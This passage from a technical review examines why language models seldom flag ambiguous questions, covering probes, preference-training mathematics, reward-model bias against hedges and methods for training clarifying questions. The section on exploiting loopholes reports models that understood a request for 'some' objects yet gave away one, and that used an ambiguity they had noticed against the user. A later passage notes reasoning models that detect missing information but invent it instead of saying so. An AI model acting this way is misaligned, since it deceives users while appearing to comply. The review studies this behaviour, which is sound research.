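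Averaging over tokens could turn such a constant into a measure of length. Suppose that neuron has a value of 360 on the first token and near zero on every other token. Its average is then about 45 for a question of eight tokens and about 30 for one of twelve. A probe could use this neuron alone to tell short questions from long ones.

Several other findings fit this explanation:

- Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that Mistral 7B's huge value moves from the first full stop to the start-of-text marker when the marker is present, which leaves a single large value to average.
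- Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced the huge values in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with their averages and saw almost no change in the models' predictions, so the values themselves hold little information about the text.
- Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that 99.77% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary trigger huge values when they come first, whatever they mean.

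The link to length is an untested inference from separate papers. It rests on a matching position in only one model, Mistral. Length alone might also not be enough for 90% accuracy, since some clear questions are short and some ambiguous ones are long.

In one of two checks relevant to this objection, Zhang and colleagues applied the probes to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of mostly unambiguous quiz questions, and the probes correctly classified 89–98% of them as clear. These questions were not rewritten from ambiguous ones, so the probes were not just detecting signs of editing. But quiz questions tend to be long and detailed, and a probe that detected length or detail would also classify them as clear. Short clear questions would be a better test. AmbigQA contains many questions that its annotators judged clear as written, including the 425 that Su and Cardie used.

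The other check was to train a probe on one dataset and test it on the other. The probes transferred well, and the most important neurons were the same in both datasets. This suggests the probes don't rely on a quirk of one dataset, but they could be relying on a quirk that both share. The clear questions in both datasets contain added detail, so a probe that detected only length would transfer just as well.

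The signal also appears suspiciously early, with the single neuron in Gemma giving over 90% accuracy by the second layer. To recognise that "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, a model has to know that there are several films, and two layers leave little room to retrieve that knowledge. But it can detect a question's length, or the presence of a date or place name, almost immediately.

Steering doesn't settle the question either. The model had abstained on all the ambiguous questions used to find the steering direction, so the two groups of questions differed in the model's behaviour as well as in ambiguity. The direction may therefore control abstention in general, and some of the steered replies suggest that it does. After steering, Gemma declined to name the prime minister of Iraq, saying it lacked real-time information, but did not mention a second reading of the question. The judge's instructions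 counted such replies as acceptable abstentions. Zhang and colleagues also did not report steering on clear questions, where a direction specific to ambiguity should have less effect than one that controls abstention in general.

The preliminary *U-Space* probe turned differences between a model's internal states into words such as "ambiguous". Its results are harder to explain as an effect of length. They suggest that models represent ambiguity in some form, but do not show how reliably models detect it.

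### Exploiting a second reading

Another way to test whether a model notices an ambiguity is to give it a goal that the ambiguity would help it meet. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the rings. People who say "some" normally mean more than one, but a model could give away a single ring and claim to have complied.

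To check whether the models understood the request, Choi and colleagues separately asked them whether the user wanted one object or more than one. All but the smallest models chose "more than one" every time. Llama 3.1 70B always answered correctly, yet it gave away just one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Neither model was more generous when it had 10,000 objects instead of ten.

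A second experiment tested whether models would switch between readings. For example, a tax rule might set a rate of 30% for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity" and 10% for everyone else. An unmarried donor in New York is covered if the rule means "(lives in Texas and is married) or has donated", but not if it means "lives in Texas and (is married or has donated)". A tax agent who wants to pay less will choose the second reading. Choi and colleagues paired each such case with one in which the two rates were swapped, so a model has to change its reading to get the lower rate in both. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more inclined to exploit these ambiguities than the ones about "some".

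These results are better evidence that models recognize ambiguity than a label is, because the models acted on a second reading without being asked whether the instruction was ambiguous. Choi and colleagues also found that models that exploited loopholes often discussed the ambiguity and conflicting goals in their written reasoning. In those cases, the models noticed the ambiguity and used it against the user instead of raising it.

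However, the instruction to keep as many rings as possible made the ambiguity easy to find, because it gave the model a reason to look for another reading. A user who asks who played Annie gives the model no such reason. Giving away one ring is also the easiest way to satisfy both instructions, so a model could do it without considering what "some" might mean. The experiment shows that some models can find and use an ambiguity when it serves a goal, but it doesn't measure how often they notice one without such a goal.

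It also shows that recognition and behaviour are only loosely connected. The Qwen2.5 models understood the request for "some" objects perfectly at every size, but tended to give away more than one instead of exploiting the loophole. The larger models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, understood it just as well and did not exploit the loophole either.

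### What this means for the reward and detection views

Poor detection can't fully explain why models don't mention ambiguity, because a model that can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones could just as easily ask for clarification every time. When Su and Cardie asked GPT-4o to label questions, it labelled most of the clear ones as ambiguous, but when it answered ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification only 0.5% of the time. Its threshold for raising an ambiguity must have been much higher when answering than when labelling. A learned habit of answering could explain this, although the instruction to answer directly may account for part of the difference.

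The detection view explains why removing that habit would not be enough. If GPT-4o had flagged every question it labelled as ambiguous, it would have flagged most of the clear ones too, and users would soon have learned to ignore the flags. GPT-4 would have missed most of the ambiguous questions, so detection seems to be its main obstacle. This assessment would change if the probes still separated ambiguous questions from equally short clear ones, because the models would then have a much more accurate signal than their labels suggest.

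These experiments support the claim that models can recognise some ambiguity that they do not mention. They do not show that training on raters' preferences causes this, because none of them compared a model before and after such training.

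## How preference training changes the tendency

The reward view depends on two claims that researchers can check separately: that replies that flag ambiguity score lower in training than replies that don't, and that the gap is large enough to change what the model writes. The size of that change follows from the mathematics of preference training, under which a mild dislike among raters can make a model almost stop flagging ambiguity.

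### From ratings to behaviour

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' existing judgments of reply pairs as probable as possible.

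Scores alone would be a poor target for training the language model, because it could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. For a given request, training aims to maximise

$$\text{the average of } \left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \,\right]$$

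Here y is a reply, π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes it. The average runs over the replies that the model in training writes, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible outcome has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the quantity above cancels the reference model, leaving β log Z minus β times the average of log(π(y)/π\*(y)). That average is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are the same, so π\* gives the highest possible value.

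Suppose that the reference model flags 20% of ambiguous requests, that flagging always lowers a reply's score by one point, and that β is 0.5. The odds of flagging start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by e^(−1/0.5), or about 0.135, which reduces them to 0.034. The model now flags about 3% of ambiguous requests, although raters in this example preferred the flagged reply in 27% of comparisons. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model, such as a β of 0.1, the model flags about one ambiguous request in 88,000.

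A blanket dislike of flags also affects clear requests. By the same arithmetic, if the reference model wrongly flagged 5% of them, training would lower that rate to 0.7%. This training multiplies the odds of flagging by the same factor for clear and ambiguous requests, so the model's sensitivity is unchanged but its threshold rises, as the reward view holds. Training could also increase flagging. If flags on ambiguous requests scored one point *higher*, the flagging rate would rise from 20% to 65%. Rewards designed to produce flagging rely on this effect.

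These figures are idealized, because real training stops before it reaches the optimum and flagged replies don't all lose the same number of points. DPO has the same optimum, so it also tends to magnify score differences. But the formula doesn't show whether flagged replies score lower in the first place.

### How hedges score

Most of the evidence about reward model scores concerns hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" They varied the wording of the reply, using 30 phrasings common in language model output. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones (such as "I'm 100% certain it's...") 0.82, and hedged ones (such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's...") −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies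 implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

The preference data behind this reward model was much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues searched four of its training datasets and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose emphatic texts less often than plain ones, and emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

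So the annotators disliked expressions of doubt but did not prefer expressions of certainty. Training a model on their choices rewards it for dropping "I think" but not for adding "I'm certain", which makes a plain answer such as "Aileen Quinn" the safest reply.

It is less clear how a mild bias in the data became such a heavy penalty in the reward model. The test may be part of the reason, because it used one-line answers about capital cities, where a hedge is almost the only thing that can affect the score. Raters judge a long reply as a whole, and a hedge is only one phrase in it. Good answers about capitals also rarely need a hedge. The 99.7% figure therefore can't be applied to ordinary conversations.

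The annotators' dislike of hedges was a poor guide to what helps users. Zhou and colleagues also had people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin, in which players could accept Marvin's answer or look it up. Players who saw only the opening words of a reply relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply was hedged. In a version where Marvin hedged exactly when it was wrong, players made the right choice in 97% of rounds. People can use accurate hedges well, and they interpret an unhedged answer as confident.

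Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training, prompting each to express how certain it was. The original GPT-3 and a version with supervised fine-tuning both produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while a preference-trained version produced more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. This fits the reward view, but OpenAI may have changed more than the preference training between versions, and Llama 2's chat models also went through supervised fine-tuning.

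### Changing the reward

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to isolating the cause. They took pairs of replies from a benchmark for reward models and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each reply. When two copies of a reply differed only in that score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher one, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply in a pair had a low confidence score and the worse reply had a high one, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than they had without the scores.

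The language models behaved as those scores would predict. On multiple-choice questions, two models with only supervised fine-tuning stated confidence levels across much of the scale, while their preference-trained versions mostly stated levels near the top. One preference-trained version was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with DPO, so the effect isn't limited to one algorithm.

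Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model by training it further on examples in which a good reply should score higher when it states high confidence and a bad reply should score higher when it states low confidence. Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model brought stated confidence closer to accuracy than ordinary training did. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell by 6.44 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. A control run that used the same requests for a confidence score but kept the ordinary reward model was less well calibrated.

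Another version of the method leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. A reply that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above the recent average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. This also improved calibration.

The control run makes this the best evidence here that the reward itself affects how much doubt a model expresses. But a model can give a confidence score, or any other hedge, without mentioning the other possible readings.

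Newer reward models still penalize expressed uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the OpenAssistant model from Zhou and colleagues' study and four newer ones, including one that led a prominent leaderboard. It measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, before and after adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think..." to the correct answer. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 percentage points of accuracy. The OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4 points, but it had little accuracy to lose, since on school mathematics it picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

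The bias against hedging is strong in the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time, although that is where a hedge is most useful. The bias varies with the questions. On a set with plausible wrong answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

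Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in each model's internal numbers that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and deleted it from the calculation. The penalties shrank to less than four points in either direction, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. So these reward models could identify good replies without penalising hedges. They did not train language models with the corrected scores, so they did not test whether those models would hedge more.

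They also found a bias against long answers that could affect whether models flag ambiguity by listing several answers. When they rewrote correct mathematics answers to be two to three times as long, the OpenAssistant model scored them above wrong answers more often than before, while the four newer models did so less often. For the Allen Institute's model, the rate fell from 81% to 56%. Developers had trained the newer models not to favour long replies, and apparently overcorrected. A reply that gives an answer for each version of *Annie* is longer than one that gives a single name, so a reward model with this bias might score it lower for length alone, though they did not test such lists.

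### Whether clarifying questions become rarer

Raters may dislike clarifying questions even more than hedges, because a hedged reply still gives an answer. If so, preference training would probably suppress questions even more. The studies of hedges can't confirm this, because they scored only statements of confidence. The direct evidence comes mainly from Shaikh and colleagues, and it is more mixed than their summary suggests.

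The researchers used GPT-4 to count three "grounding acts" in the experts' turns: clarifying questions about what someone meant, follow-up questions seeking more information about something already understood, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They studied 100 conversations each on emotional support, teaching and persuasion. The 77.5% gap between GPT-3.5 and the human experts covers all three acts, but only clarifying questions flag ambiguity. GPT-3.5 asked none in the emotional-support and persuasion conversations. In teaching, it asked one in 0.57% of its turns, compared with 3.77% for human teachers.

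Shaikh and colleagues couldn't tell from GPT-3.5 which stage of training was responsible, so they turned to open models whose stages they could compare. They trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained with DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the share of turns in the emotional-support conversations that contained each act.

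| Speaker | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.05% |
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.47% |
| Mistral 7B, supervised then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.93% |
| Llama 7B, base model | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.01% |
| Llama 7B, supervised | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.24% |
| Llama 7B, supervised then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.11% |
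| Llama 7B, supervised then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.58% |

Preference training made follow-up questions rarer in all three comparisons, but it didn't consistently reduce clarifying questions. The rate of clarifying questions doubled in Mistral, barely fell in Llama with DPO and rose 15% in Llama with PPO. The paper's conclusion that preference training erodes grounding therefore doesn't hold for clarifying questions. The average fall of 7.0% that it reports for grounding acts in Llama after PPO combines the rise in clarifying questions with drops in follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

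These changes are too small to show that preference training made Mistral ask fewer clarifying questions. At the rates in the table, each version asked at most about ten across all 100 conversations, and the margins of error overlap.

Preference training did seem to change *when* the models asked questions. Shaikh and colleagues scored how closely the turns in which a model used an act matched the human supporter's, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For clarifying questions, Llama's score fell from 14.4 after supervised training to 5.2 with DPO and 6.5 with PPO. Mistral's agreement on all three acts declined as DPO went on.

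A blanket penalty on questions would have the opposite effect, making them rarer without changing where the model asks them. If the result is reliable, preference training made the model worse at choosing when to ask, which is closer to a loss of sensitivity than to a raised threshold. But agreement scores based on so few questions are unstable. The timing of human questions is also an imperfect standard, since two professionals who continued the same conversations agreed only moderately.

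The table also suggests that earlier stages of training contribute to the tendency. Before any preference training, Mistral already asked far fewer clarifying questions than people did. Its supervised examples came from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic dialogues, and only 11.8% of the samples contained any question from the assistant. Base Llama asked clarifying questions about as often as the human supporters, and its rate dropped most during supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate examples that rarely contain clarifying questions will rarely ask them, whatever raters prefer later.

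Shaikh and colleagues found that UltraFeedback, the preference data they used for Mistral's DPO training, disfavoured questions, which appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. Yet Mistral asked no fewer clarifying questions after training on this data. The count includes questions that clarify nothing, such as offers of further help, and the preferences were synthetic, so they are weak evidence of what people prefer.

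### Other ways to flag

Preference training could also change how models flag ambiguity without changing how often they do. Like Shaikh and colleagues, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* attributes models' handling of ambiguity to training on ratings of single turns. It proposes that such training encourages both direct answers and long replies that cover many possibilities. GPT-4 behaved broadly in this way, answering directly most of the time even when a request lacked critical information. This explanation is a conjecture, and the paper's experiments changed GPT-4's instructions, not its training. If it is right, the number of clarifying questions could fall while the total number of flags stayed level or rose.

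*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure. Its 20 datasets contain questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, mixed with questions that it should. It counts clarifying questions, caveats, answers for several readings and admissions of ignorance as "abstention", so the term is closer to flagging than to refusal. But some questions have false premises or concern unsolved problems, which are not cases of ambiguity. An automatic judge sorted the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

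They tested Tülu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute, which has published a checkpoint after each stage of their training. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom release such checkpoints, which is one reason comparisons between stages rely on small or older models.

| Stage of Tülu 3 | Unanswerable questions flagged, 8B model | Unanswerable questions flagged, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
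| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 53% | 67% |
| After rewards for correctness | 51% | 66% |

DPO raised the rate by ten points in both model sizes. This is evidence against the claim that preference training suppresses flagging in general, and it fits the formula, in which the effect depends entirely on which responses the preference data favours. Tülu's preference data may have favoured caution more than UltraFeedback did.

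Contrary to the trend, training made Tülu less likely to point out when a problem lacked a fact needed to solve it, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such problems. Again, the decline seems to come from imitation rather than from preference training. The best evidence for the detection view concerns this same kind of omission.

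For hedges, there is evidence at every step: annotators mildly disfavour them, reward models penalise them heavily, and changing the reward changes how much confidence models express. For clarifying questions, there is evidence at only some steps. One synthetic dataset disfavours questions of all kinds, but the models trained with DPO or PPO did not ask measurably fewer clarifying questions. The claim that preference training taught models not to ask is therefore largely an inference from the evidence on hedges.

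### Rewards for correctness alone

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading, which uses no human preferences, is enough to discourage models from admitting doubt. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is never worse than abstaining and is better whenever the guess might be right. In their example, Model A always signals when it is unsure, and Model B, which is identical except that it guesses, scores higher. Since most benchmarks grade this way, developers who optimise for them will tend to produce models like B.

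Kalai and colleagues discuss ignorance, but their argument also applies to ambiguity. Suppose that a grader's stored answer to "Who played Annie?" is equally likely to be any of the three actresses. A model that names one scores a third of a point on average, while a model that asks a clarifying question scores zero. With β at 0.1, that gap would reduce the rate of clarifying questions from 20% to about 0.9% under the formula for the best policy. A list of all three names might get full marks or none, depending on the grader. This could happen even if no rater disliked clarifying questions, and changing the raters would not prevent it.

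Right-or-wrong grading therefore differs from preference training, although both broadly fit the reward view. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced certain hallucinations. Their account of grading is an argument about incentives, not an experiment, so it needs evidence from models trained with such grading.

The usual evidence that reasoning training reduces flagging comes from AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 66% of the questions that called for it, while DeepSeek's reasoning version of it flagged 46%. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 71%, while its reasoning version, s1.1, flagged 43%. The average drop was 24 percentage points, and flagging fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models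 were otherwise more accurate.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding correctness, however. Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that another model had written, without any reinforcement learning of their own. They may have picked up the habits of a model trained on correctness, or learned from their examples that every problem has an answer. The last stage of Tülu 3's training is a more direct test because it used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. That stage lowered the flagging rate by one or two points. The direction fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, but the effect was small, at least in training of that length.

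Doubt appeared more often in the reasoning models' chains of reasoning than in their final answers, and in some cases the models invented the missing information and continued. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at flagging unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it became worse at flagging them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, part of what these models lose is the tendency to report a problem, not the ability to detect it.

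### What models learn from text

The formula for the best policy starts from the reference model's behavior, which comes partly from pretraining. If that model rarely flags ambiguity before preference training, a low rate afterward is weak evidence of the raters' preferences. With the one-point penalty and β of 0.5 from the earlier example, a model that initially flags ambiguity only 4% of the time drops to about 0.6%.

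Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, studied what pretraining produces alone. They trained a small model of 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese, with no fine-tuning or preference training. The model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, so its internal probabilities contained some information about what was familiar.

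That information did not show up as doubt in the model's replies. The model used expressions such as "not known" or "never heard of" in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question, but in only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to etiquette. In classical texts, an official often begins with "This foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. The model had learned to use such phrases where etiquette called for them, rather than when it lacked information.

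The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% comes from only seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. In their comparison across languages, four sizes of GPT-2 trained on English web pages hedged about 4% of the time whether or not the question was answerable, while three Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and web text almost never hedged. Ulmer and colleagues found that the mix of certain and uncertain language in pretraining text varies between domains. How often a base model hedges seems to depend on how common hedging is in the text it was trained on.

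Chen and colleagues counted hedges by searching for set phrases, and all eight of their models were small by current standards, so larger base models might behave differently. Their study is also about admitting ignorance, and a model could learn to ask "Which film?" from dialogues in its pretraining text without learning to admit what it doesn't know. Base Llama asks clarifying questions about as often as human supporters do, which suggests that models learn some of this from pretraining.

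Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training, such as preference training, before they will say they don't know something, but did not test this by adding such training to their model. Their conclusion gives preference training almost the opposite of its role in Su and Cardie's explanation, but the two accounts are compatible. Base models may hedge by convention, with little connection to what they know, and preference training can then either link those hedges to real doubt or remove them, depending on which replies score well.

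## Ways of training models to flag ambiguity

Preference training makes flags rarer only if flagged replies score lower, so a developer who wants more flags can change the scoring to favor them. The model may then flag clear requests too. A good method must raise the flagging rate on ambiguous requests much more than the false-flag rate, which is the share of clear requests that the model flags as ambiguous.

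### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, start from the same suspicion as Shaikh and colleagues, that a rater who sees only one turn can't tell what a clarifying question is worth. Their remedy is to let the conversation run for one more exchange before comparing the replies. People could do the rating, but the paper simulates them:

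1. Take a question for which annotators have accepted several answers, and create one simulated user for each answer.
2. For each candidate clarifying question, have a second model write the reply that each user would give.
3. Have the model answer each user, and score the clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted.
4. Score a direct answer by the share of users who wanted that answer.
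5. Prefer the reply with the higher score, or the direct answer if there is a tie.

One method scores a response by the share of users who end up with the right answer. Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. Answering "Aileen Quinn" is right for one of them and scores 1/3. Asking "Which film do you mean?" scores 1 if the model then names the right actress for each film, though a rater who sees only the first turn may well rank it last. For "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?", asking and answering both score 1, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The method therefore favors asking only when it gets more users the right answer.

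The score also depends on which answers the model can give. A model that can name only Aileen Quinn will satisfy one user in three whether or not it asks a question, and the tie is broken in favor of answering directly. This stops the model from asking questions when it can't use the reply, but it also means that the user isn't told about the other films.

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B with these labels and tested them on AmbigQA. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that a system finds with the share of its own answers that are right. F1 was 4–5% higher than with single-turn labels. When they trained models to choose between asking and answering, the choice was 3% more accurate than with existing methods. These gains are modest. The accuracy figure also counts missed ambiguities and needless questions together, so it doesn't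 show which became rarer.

The simulated users also make asking look better than it might be in practice. They always reply and never mind being asked. Each accepted answer gets one simulated user, however few real people would want it. Suppose that 95% of people who ask when *MasterChef Junior* starts mean the American broadcast. With one user per reading, the direct answer scores 1/2 and the clarifying question scores 1. Weighted by what people really mean, the scores are 0.95 and 1, and a penalty of more than 0.05 for the extra turn would reverse the ranking. The method penalizes that turn only when scores are tied, so the answer-first objection applies fully to these labels.

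Later work has moved from one simulated exchange to longer conversations and reinforcement learning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that researchers still rely on simulated users because learning from the outcome of a conversation can take a great many trial conversations, which would otherwise each need a person. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model both for completing the task and for the quality of each clarifying question, as scored by a judge model, because outcomes alone may not teach it when to ask or what to ask. The paper reports more successful tasks and shorter dialogues.

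Training a model on incomplete requests is not enough by itself to make it reliably flag ambiguity. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents that use software tools with simulated users who described their needs less fully than usual. The trained agents sometimes acted without confirmation, possibly because they had learned to guess what simulated users tend to leave out, which may differ from what real users leave out.

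### Selecting examples by the model's own uncertainty

Annotators may call a question ambiguous when the model has no way of seeing why. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, give the example of a question about "the national championship". A model that knows of championships in tennis, golf and other sports can see several readings, while a model that knows of only one can't. Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), therefore lets the model's own uncertainty choose the training examples. It has four stages:

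1. The model answers the 10,036 training questions in AmbigQA. The questions it handles correctly go into one pool and its failures into another. An ambiguous question that it answers without asking for clarification counts as a failure.
2. The model rewrites each failed question to add any missing detail, or repeats the question if it seems clear. "How many pages in a brave new world?" becomes a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. If the rewrite lowers the model's uncertainty by more than a set threshold, the question counts as ambiguous, whatever the annotators said.
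3. Each question selected in this way gets a request for clarification as its target reply. In one version this is a stock phrase, and in another the model writes a specific request, such as "Which edition of the book are you interested in?"
4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give these replies, along with its correct replies to an equal number of questions from the first pool.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. At position *i* in a text *x*, the model gives each possible token *v* a probability, and the entropy there is

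$$H_{x,i} = -\sum_{v} p_{x,i}(v)\,\log p_{x,i}(v)$$

The entropy at a token position is zero when the model is certain of the token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The entropy of a text is the average over all its positions, and the information gain is the entropy of the question minus that of the model's rewrite. Kim and colleagues set the threshold for this gain at 0.1. If a question has an average entropy of 2.4 and its rewrite 2.1, the gain is 0.3, so the question enters the training set as ambiguous. A question that the model repeats unchanged has a gain of zero and is left out.

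The formula measures how predictable the words of the *question* are, not how sure the model is of the answer. Later words in a long sentence are often easier to predict because more context precedes them, so a rewrite might score a gain just because it is longer. The probes of Zhang and Duan's team may also be detecting length rather than ambiguity. Still, the measure picks out useful examples. Kim and colleagues used only questions that annotators had labelled ambiguous, and trained one model on those with the largest gains and another on those with the smallest. On held-out questions about places, the first scored 41.0 for detecting ambiguity and the second 35.0.

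Training Llama 2 7B took only 3,088 examples and about half an hour per run on one GPU. The table gives that model's ambiguity score on five datasets it had not trained on. The score is again an F1, from 0 to 100, which combines the share of ambiguous questions for which the model asked for clarification with the share of its clarification requests that concerned ambiguous questions. The first column of figures, calculated from the number of questions of each kind rather than taken from the paper, gives the score of a model that always asks for clarification.

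| Held-out dataset | Always asking | Prompt that mentions ambiguity | Trained on all human labels | APA, specific requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA, place | 33.8 | 32.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| SituatedQA, time | 38.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
| AmbigTriviaQA | 66.7 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| AmbigWebQuestions | 66.7 | 62.4 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| AmbigFreebaseQA | 66.7 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 84.9 |

APA beat training on all the human labels while using less than a third as many examples, which supports selecting questions that the model itself can see as ambiguous. Its lead over a model that always asks is less impressive, at only 3 points on questions that depend on time. The lead is widest on AmbigFreebaseQA, where GPT-4o created the ambiguous questions by making clear ones vaguer and human annotators checked them. A model might notice a deleted detail more easily than an ambiguity that arose naturally.

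An F1 score also doesn't show how often the model flags clear questions. AmbigTriviaQA has as many ambiguous questions as clear ones, so a model could score 75.7 by flagging 90% of the ambiguous questions and 48% of the clear ones, or by flagging 70% and 15%, which would be a very different experience for users.

Kim and colleagues checked whether training made models worse at handling clear questions. They counted how often a trained model asked for clarification on clear questions it had answered correctly before training, and APA generally had the lowest rate of the trained methods. They also report a separate score for clear questions, but it counts every direct answer to an ambiguous question as an error, so it can rise even if the model answers no more clear questions correctly. On AmbigTriviaQA the score rose from 47.7 to 59.3, but a model that kept all its old replies to clear questions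 and asked about every ambiguous one would have gone from 47.7 to 71.5.

### Rewarding a list of readings

A clarifying question delays the answer, so Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to answer every reading in one response. The model reasons about what the user might mean, then lists up to five readings with an answer for each. If a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to the thrillers.

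The training data need to contain only the accepted answers, and not the readings behind them. A matching procedure pairs each of the model's answers with at most one accepted answer. The reward then takes one of two forms:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{\text{matched answers}}{\text{accepted answers}} \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{\text{matched answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

Recall is the share of a question's valid readings that the model finds. If a question has three and the model finds two, it scores 2/3, and wrong extra answers don't lower the score. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. If a question has one reading and the model gives three answers, one of them right, it scores 1/3. A model scored on recall alone would do best by always listing five answers, while a model scored on precision alone would do best by always giving one.

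Together, the two rewards favor listing answers when a question is more likely ambiguous than not. Suppose a model can answer every reading of a question, and assigns probability *p* to the question having *k* readings and 1 − *p* to its having only one. Listing all *k* answers earns *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k* on average, while giving only the most obvious answer earns *p*/*k* + (1 − *p*). The list earns more whenever *p* is above one half, whatever the value of *k*.

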